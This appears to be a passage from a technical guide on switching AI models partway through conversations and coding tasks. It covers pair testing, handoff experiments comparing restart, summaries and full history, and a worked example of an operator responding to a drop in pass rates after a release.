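The additive model explains 83% of the variance on CoQA and 85% on Multi-IF in the data used to fit it. A fairer check, which fits the model to all pairs but one and predicts the missing effect, lowers these figures to 70% and 74%. Given the spread of the effects, that means a typical error of about 0.8 points on CoQA and 2.3 on Multi-IF. The Multi-IF error is too large to clear a pair with a 3-point margin. For a switch from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5-mini on Multi-IF, the additive model predicts a gain of 3.0 points, but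 the measured effect was a loss of 0.5.

Some of the good fit may also be due to chance, because any noise in a suffix model's shared baseline run counts toward its β. Repeating the baseline on new conversations would show how much of a model's apparent susceptibility is real.

Prefix influence has a correlation of about 0.6 between the two benchmarks, and suffix susceptibility only about 0.2. With only nine models, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly −0.1 to 0.9 for prefix influence and −0.5 to 0.8 for suffix susceptibility. GPT-5-nano had the most harmful prefix influence on both benchmarks. Continuing from other models' turns raised Haiku's score by an average of 2.2 points on CoQA and lowered it by 2.0 on Multi-IF. For a new task, an operator could use the old prefix influences as a first guess about which pairs to test, but should measure suffix susceptibility again.

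The same approach could reduce testing when an operator adds a new model. The operator could test it after three existing models and before three others, use the results to get rough values of α and β, and then predict the remaining ten of its 16 pairs. Nobody seems to have checked how accurate these predictions would be. The leave-one-out test predicted each missing pair with the other 71 already known, which is much easier.

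### When to test again

The pair needs a new test whenever either model is updated, or when the system prompt, the tools or the way the application shortens histories changes. The test also needs repeating because traffic changes. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest testing on the most recent conversations. No study seems to have established how often to repeat the test, but monthly seems reasonable for a busy pair. Running a fixed set of old prefixes alongside the fresh ones helps explain changes in the results. If results get worse only on the fresh set, the conversations have probably changed rather than the model. Backup models for outages need testing in advance because there is no time to test them once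 the main model is down.

Cursor, a coding tool that lets users change models mid-chat, has published the most detailed public account of how an operator prepares for switches. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz say Cursor spends weeks adapting its software to each new model, using offline tests and staff trials, and runs A/B tests on real usage. Cursor tells a model when it is taking over from another, but still generally advises users to stay with one model throughout a conversation. Heule and Katz don't mention testing particular pairs, and no operator seems to have published measurements from its own traffic comparing conversations with a switch to those without one.

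After a pair goes into service, the operator can compare the replay test's prediction with live results for the first turn after each switch. OpenAI checks its own forecasts this way, running the same graders on real traffic after each release. If the predicted loss is one point and the live loss is five, the operator should check the test setup and the choice of prefixes before relying on the method for another pair.

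## Limiting the damage when a switch goes badly

A pair of models can pass its replay test and still cause harm after deployment, because traffic can shift, or a new release can change what the application passes to the new model. When an alarm fires, the operator can restart the affected tasks, pass less history to the new model, tell it about the switch, keep sessions on one model, switch sessions back, or block the pair. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from coding agents, and the best choice depends heavily on whether the session moved to a stronger or a weaker model.

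### The largest experiment on unfinished work

*The Handoff Tax* (August 2026), by researchers at Amazon Web Services, tested switching models partway through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real issue from an open-source project, and tests determine whether the agent's code resolves it. The researchers paired a cheap model with a strong one from the same vendor: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. One model started each task and the other finished it. They tried both orders and seven switch points, ranging from the step by which 5% of the starting model's solo runs had ended to the median length of those runs.

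The new model always got the code files as the old model had left them. The researchers varied what else it received:

- the full history
- a summary written by the old model
- a summary that the new model wrote itself after reading the full history
- no history, only the task and a note that a previous agent had worked on it

With the solo runs, that makes 58 configurations per vendor and 58,000 runs in total. To compare them, the researchers defined *quality recovery*:

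(pass rate after the switch − weak model alone) / (strong model alone − weak model alone)

A recovery of 0% means the pass rate was no better than the weak model's alone, and 100% means it matched the strong model's alone. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full history, the average pass rates give a recovery of (69.2 − 60.7) / (79.2 − 60.7) = 46%. The published figure is 47% because it is the average of the ratios at each switch point.

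The table shows quality recovery and, for moves to the stronger model, the mean cost per task.

| What the new model gets | Haiku → Opus | Luna → Sol | Opus → Haiku | Sol → Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47%, $1.61 | 36%, $0.36 | 50% | 79% |
| Old model's summary | 60%, $0.75 | 40%, $0.27 | 56% | 72% |
| New model's summary | 49%, $0.98 | 40%, $0.43 | 42% | 75% |
| Edited files only | 64%, $0.81 | 84%, $0.50 | 28% | 53% |
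| Nothing (restart) | 100%, $0.90 | 100%, $0.51 | – | – |

The results cover only two pairs of models, and the researchers ran each task once per configuration, so they couldn't measure how much results vary when the same agent repeats a task. They also fixed the switch points in advance, so the transcripts were probably better than those from tasks that a live service moves to a stronger model because they are going badly.

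### Restarting the task

For the Claude pair, restarting was cheaper than continuing and solved more tasks. Discarding Haiku's work at the switch and starting Opus from the original code cost $0.90 a task, including Haiku's cost before the switch, and solved 79.2% of tasks. Continuing from the full history cost $1.61 a task and solved 69.2%. Letting Haiku finish its run before starting Opus afresh would still have cost only $1.12. The researchers calculated the restart figures from separate solo runs, which is reasonable because a restarted Opus sees none of Haiku's work.

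Continuing from Haiku's full transcript is expensive because the transcript is long and Opus has to process it again at every step. Haiku works in many small steps, about 80 per task when it works alone, compared with 31 for Opus. Each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much with the full transcript as with Haiku's summary.

For the GPT pair, restarting costs $0.51 and continuing costs $0.36, but restarting raises the pass rate from 67.5% to 83.7%. Each additional solved task therefore costs about $0.93, which most companies that pay programmers would accept.

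An operator who plans to continue should also switch early. Opus recovered 57% of the quality gap when it took over with the full history at one of the three earliest switch points, and 39% at one of the four latest. Sol recovered 44% and 30%, respectively.

Restarting makes less sense when the first model's work consists of facts that remain useful. The researchers also tested the GPT pair on 200 hard questions that require web searches. Sol recovered 95.8% of the quality gap when it continued Luna's search, and it needed about three fewer steps than when it restarted. Continuing was still more expensive, because the longer transcript added more cost than the skipped steps saved.

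The pattern changes more when the user reveals the requirements gradually. In 535 conversations that added one requirement per turn, Opus recovered 86% of the gap after taking over from Haiku, while Haiku recovered only 31% after taking over from Opus. The new model is the first to receive the complete request, so it helps if that model is stronger. A chat service operator therefore has less reason to restart a conversation that has just moved to a stronger model.

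Continuing can also rescue tasks in simulated environments. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) trained a router to decide when a cheap agent should hand over to a stronger one, which then continued from the current state. With the router, the agents solved 159 of 274 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, compared with 137 when the switch always came at the same step, at a similar average cost. Lei and Huang don't report what a restart would have achieved.

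A restart is safe only if the operator can undo what the first model did, which is possible for changes to code files but not for sent emails. When an agent acts on the outside world, the restarted model needs a list of completed actions, and even that may not be enough. In one test from *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, an earlier agent had already changed a customer's delivery address and the notes recorded this, but Qwen 3.5 Plus changed it again. There were only two such repeats in the 114 runs that used these notes. Changing an address twice is harmless, but charging a card twice isn't, so the payment tool itself should reject duplicate charges.

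### Passing on less history

If a restart would lose too much, the operator can keep the first model's work but give the new model less of the transcript. This helps when a coding task moves to a stronger model and hurts when it moves to a weaker one. Given only the edited files, Opus solved 3.1 percentage points more tasks than when given Haiku's full history (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0), and Sol solved 12.2 points more than when given Luna's (9.2 to 15.4). In the other direction, dropping the history lowered Haiku's solve rate by 4.7 points and Luna's by 5.6. With only the files, Haiku also needed 1.6 times as many steps as with a summary, and Luna needed twice as many, probably because they had to rediscover what the stronger model had already found.

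The cost of dropping Haiku's history is less certain than the effect on quality. It is $0.81 a task in the main results, but $0.94 in a second table calculated on a slightly different set of tasks. Dropping the history is cheaper than restarting at $0.81, but at $0.94 it is worse on both cost and quality.

Choi and colleagues found the same reversal in shopping, travel planning and web search. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the raw history and 29.9% with summaries. When the small model took over from the large one, summaries lowered its success rate from 28.6% to 14.7%.

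A proposed rule called DASH covers sessions that switch several times. At each switch to the stronger model, the application summarizes the weaker model's turns and leaves the stronger model's turns unchanged. At each switch to the weaker model, it passes on the whole history unchanged. DASH did better than always passing on the raw history in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order, and better than summarizing both models' turns in 11 of them. An operator can apply the rule only if the log records which model wrote each turn.

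Another option is to save the history in a file instead of deleting it. *AgentBaton* put the first model's commands and their results into a log file that the new model could search. When Qwen3.8-27B handed over to one of three stronger models, the stronger model was at least as accurate with the file as with the full transcript in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one comparison, Kimi K3 solved 62.0% of coding tasks with the file, up from 47.8% with the transcript, and the cost per task fell from $7.77 to $4.45.

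The advantage of dropping history seems to depend on a large difference in ability between the two models. KC and Budathoki interrupted a coding agent running on Qwen3.6-27B and gave its unfinished work to Qwen again, to Gemma 4 31B or to the smaller Devstral Small 2, in a total of 2,172 runs. They use the term *handoff debt* for the extra work a successor does to rediscover what its predecessor knew. Passing on history in any form, rather than the code alone, cut the median number of actions and tool results by 20–59%. Passing on the full log also raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1 percentage points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. None of these successors was much stronger than the model it replaced, so the results don't contradict those for Opus and Sol.

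Short notes kept most of the savings in effort, but the increase in solved tasks was statistically clear only for Devstral. The most structured version had fixed fields for the changed files, the last test command and its result, remaining doubts, edits that might need undoing, and the recommended next step. A program filled in the facts it could read from the log, and a model wrote the rest. With each note, the new model's first prompt was about 10,000 characters long, compared with 87,000 with the full log.

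The notes sometimes failed because they left out an exact test command or a warning. In other cases they contained a wrong interpretation, which the new model kept following. An operator who uses notes should have a program copy the commands and results into them word for word, rather than rely on a model's summary.

The history of an ordinary chat is still worth keeping after a switch, because the transcript may be the only record of what the user decided. A coding agent's files, by contrast, contain much of its progress. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* includes 739 tasks in which a model had to respect earlier choices, completed actions or progress reports. All six models tested did best with the full history. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of tasks with the full history, 52.1% with structured notes, 44.7% with only the most recent messages and 42.8% with a prose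 summary. The prose summary did worse than the recent messages alone, but some summaries had been cut to fit the length limit.

Shortening the history has two drawbacks on Claude models. After a safety refusal, Anthropic refunds the cost of loading the conversation into the fallback model's cache, but only if the retry contains exactly the same request, so sending a summary instead loses the refund. The application also has to keep the original transcript in case the session returns to an earlier model. According to Anthropic, if the application sends that model's reasoning back with a shortened history, the API either returns an error or drops the affected reasoning, depending on the `prefix_mismatch_behavior` setting.

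### Telling the new model

The cheapest response is to tell the new model that another model wrote the earlier turns. In the Amazon experiment, Opus received a message just before its first step saying that an agent using a different model had done the earlier work. The pass rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, and the cost from $1.62 to $1.67. The researchers give no margin of error for this comparison, but their margins for similar comparisons on the Claude pair are about 1.5 to 2 points either way, so the gain could easily be chance. They also tested only one wording, in one direction and on one pair of models.

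Practical instructions may help more than a notice alone. KC and Budathoki told every successor to treat the earlier agent's notes as evidence to check and the original task as the authority on what the user wanted. Every successor got this instruction, so its effect is unknown. Heule and Katz dealt with a more specific problem at Cursor. OpenAI's models learn to edit files with one kind of tool and Anthropic's with another, so the transcript can contain calls to tools that the new model doesn't have. Cursor's message tells the new model not to use them. An operator whose alarm comes from tool errors on the first few calls should try this before anything more drastic.

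Telling the model where the task stands could make a much larger difference. When researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct current state of each task instead of the history, it met every requirement in 85.3% of tasks, up from 57.9%. They took that state from the answer key, so the result is an upper limit on what notes could achieve. A live application can still supply the parts it can verify, such as which orders it has already changed or which tests passed.

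### Staying on one model or switching back

Returning a session to its original model after a bad switch adds another switch, and the original model then has to continue a conversation that includes whatever the substitute wrote. Switching back also costs money, because the provider has to process the whole request again, as Anthropic explains in its guide to prompt caching in Claude Code.

After a safety fallback, Anthropic advises developers who write their own retries to stay on the fallback model, because the original would probably decline the same conversation again. This advice is based on refusals and cost, and Anthropic publishes no quality measurements to support it. After an outage or a cost-saving switch, there is no reason to expect the original model to refuse, and on Claude it has access to its own earlier reasoning again. Switching back is more attractive in these cases, especially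 if the substitute has written only a turn or two.

Frequent switching isn't always harmful. In an experiment by Kilian Lieret (SWE-bench, 2025), a simple coding agent chose randomly between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at each step. It solved 39 of 50 tasks, while GPT-5 alone solved 32 and Sonnet alone solved 33. A lead of six tasks could be luck, but the agent also did better than either model alone on the full benchmark, where it alternated between the two and solved 333 of 500 tasks (66.6%).

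The only combination in the experiment that outperformed its best member was GPT-5 with Sonnet 4, two models that were almost equally good. GPT-5-mini mixed with the weaker GPT-5-nano solved 20 tasks, compared with 32 for GPT-5-mini alone. An operator who switches between two equally strong models may therefore have little to fix, but randomly switching to a weaker model is a poor way to save money.

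When a cost-saving switch causes the alarm, the operator can let the strong model work longer before handing over. In the *AgentBaton* experiments, Qwen3.8-27B took over coding tasks from GPT-5.6 Sol at different points. When the switch came after 30% of Sol's usual run, the pair solved 56.6% of tasks. When it came after 60%, they solved 67.3%, almost as many as Sol alone (68.1%), for about half the cost. A fixed percentage is hard to use because nobody knows in advance how long a run will be. *AgentBaton* found that successful switches tended to come once the code was mostly written, a test had given useful feedback, and only a specific repair or final check remained. Asking the strong model to recognize this moment itself worked badly. Kimi K3 never handed over in 113 tasks, and GLM-5.3 did so in six.

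### Blocking the pair

Blocking a switch from one model to another makes sense when the switch keeps causing harm after the operator has tried passing on the conversation history differently, or when a single failure could be very damaging. The block should apply in one direction only, because the reverse switch may work well. It should also specify which reasons for switching it covers, because a switch that works too poorly to use for routine cost savings may still be better than an error message during an outage.

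For Claude's safety fallbacks, an operator can replace the "default" setting with a list of up to three models, which the API tries in order. Anthropic publishes the permitted substitutes for each model, and the operator can limit the list to those that have passed a replay test. Before shortening the list, the operator should check how many more refusals that would cause.

### One alarm, from log rows to a decision

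Suppose a coding assistant starts each task on Opus 5.5 and moves it to Haiku 5.5 once the code passes a first test. About 120 tasks a day switch this way, and 43% of them end with all tests passing. On Monday, a new release starts passing on only the edited files at every switch, because this had worked well for tasks that moved from Haiku up to Opus. On Thursday morning, the CUSUM chart for finished Opus→Haiku tasks crosses its threshold of 5. The operator looks at a few rows from the log, with the test results added:

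| Session | Day | Served | Previous author | Reason | History passed on | Final tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7719 | Friday | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | cost router | all text; reasoning dropped | passed |
| 7902 | Monday | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | cost router | edited files only | failed |
| 7951 | Tuesday | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | cost router | edited files only | failed |
| 8064 | Wednesday | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | repeated test failures | edited files only | passed |

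**Finding the likely cause.** Since Monday, 125 of 360 Opus→Haiku tasks (34.7%) have passed. Haiku's results on tasks it starts itself haven't changed, so a fault in Haiku is unlikely. Results for switches up to Opus haven't changed either, although the release affected those too. The only field that differs between last week's Opus→Haiku rows and this week's is the history passed on. This difference doesn't prove the release caused the drop, but it fits the finding that weaker models need the stronger model's history.

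To stop new harm, the operator turns off the router rule, so Opus finishes the tasks it starts, and asks the engineers to restore the full history for switches from Opus to Haiku. In the Amazon experiment, Opus 4.7 alone cost $0.85 a task, compared with $0.51 when Haiku 4.5 took over with the full history. At those prices, turning off the rule costs about $41 a day, so the operator doesn't need to wait for proof of the cause.

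Forty tasks are still running on Haiku. If Haiku's edits pass their tests, the operator keeps them and lets Haiku finish with the full history. Otherwise, the application offers to restore the code as it was at the switch and lets Opus continue from its own transcript, plus any newer messages from the user, so that nothing Haiku wrote carries over. The application has to ask before restoring the code because the user may have edited the same files since the switch.

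**Repairing finished tasks.** Of the 360 finished tasks, 235 failed. About 205 would have failed at the usual rate, so the release probably caused around 30 of the failures, but nobody can tell which ones. Rerunning all 235 on Opus from the original code would cost about $200 at the experiment's prices, probably less than paying someone to sort through them.

**Tell the users.** The message should explain what changed, which work it may have affected and what the user needs to do. It shouldn't claim that the switch caused a particular failure. The operator could write:

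> On Monday we changed how our assistant passes work from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Haiku 5.5. Tasks that switched models have failed more often since then, and your task from Tuesday may have been affected. We have run it again on Opus 5.5 at no charge and saved the result as a separate branch. Your own files are unchanged. We recommend reviewing the new version before you merge it.

Once the full history is back, the operator runs a replay test, then turns the router rule back on for a random half of eligible tasks. The other half stay on Opus as a hold-out. At 60 switches a day, it takes about five days to collect the 310 tasks needed to distinguish a 43% pass rate from 35.4%. If the pass rate returns to 43%, the operator can restore the rule for all eligible tasks. If it stays near 35%, the missing history wasn't the main cause of the drop, and the operator should block switches from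 Opus to Haiku but still allow switches from Haiku to Opus.
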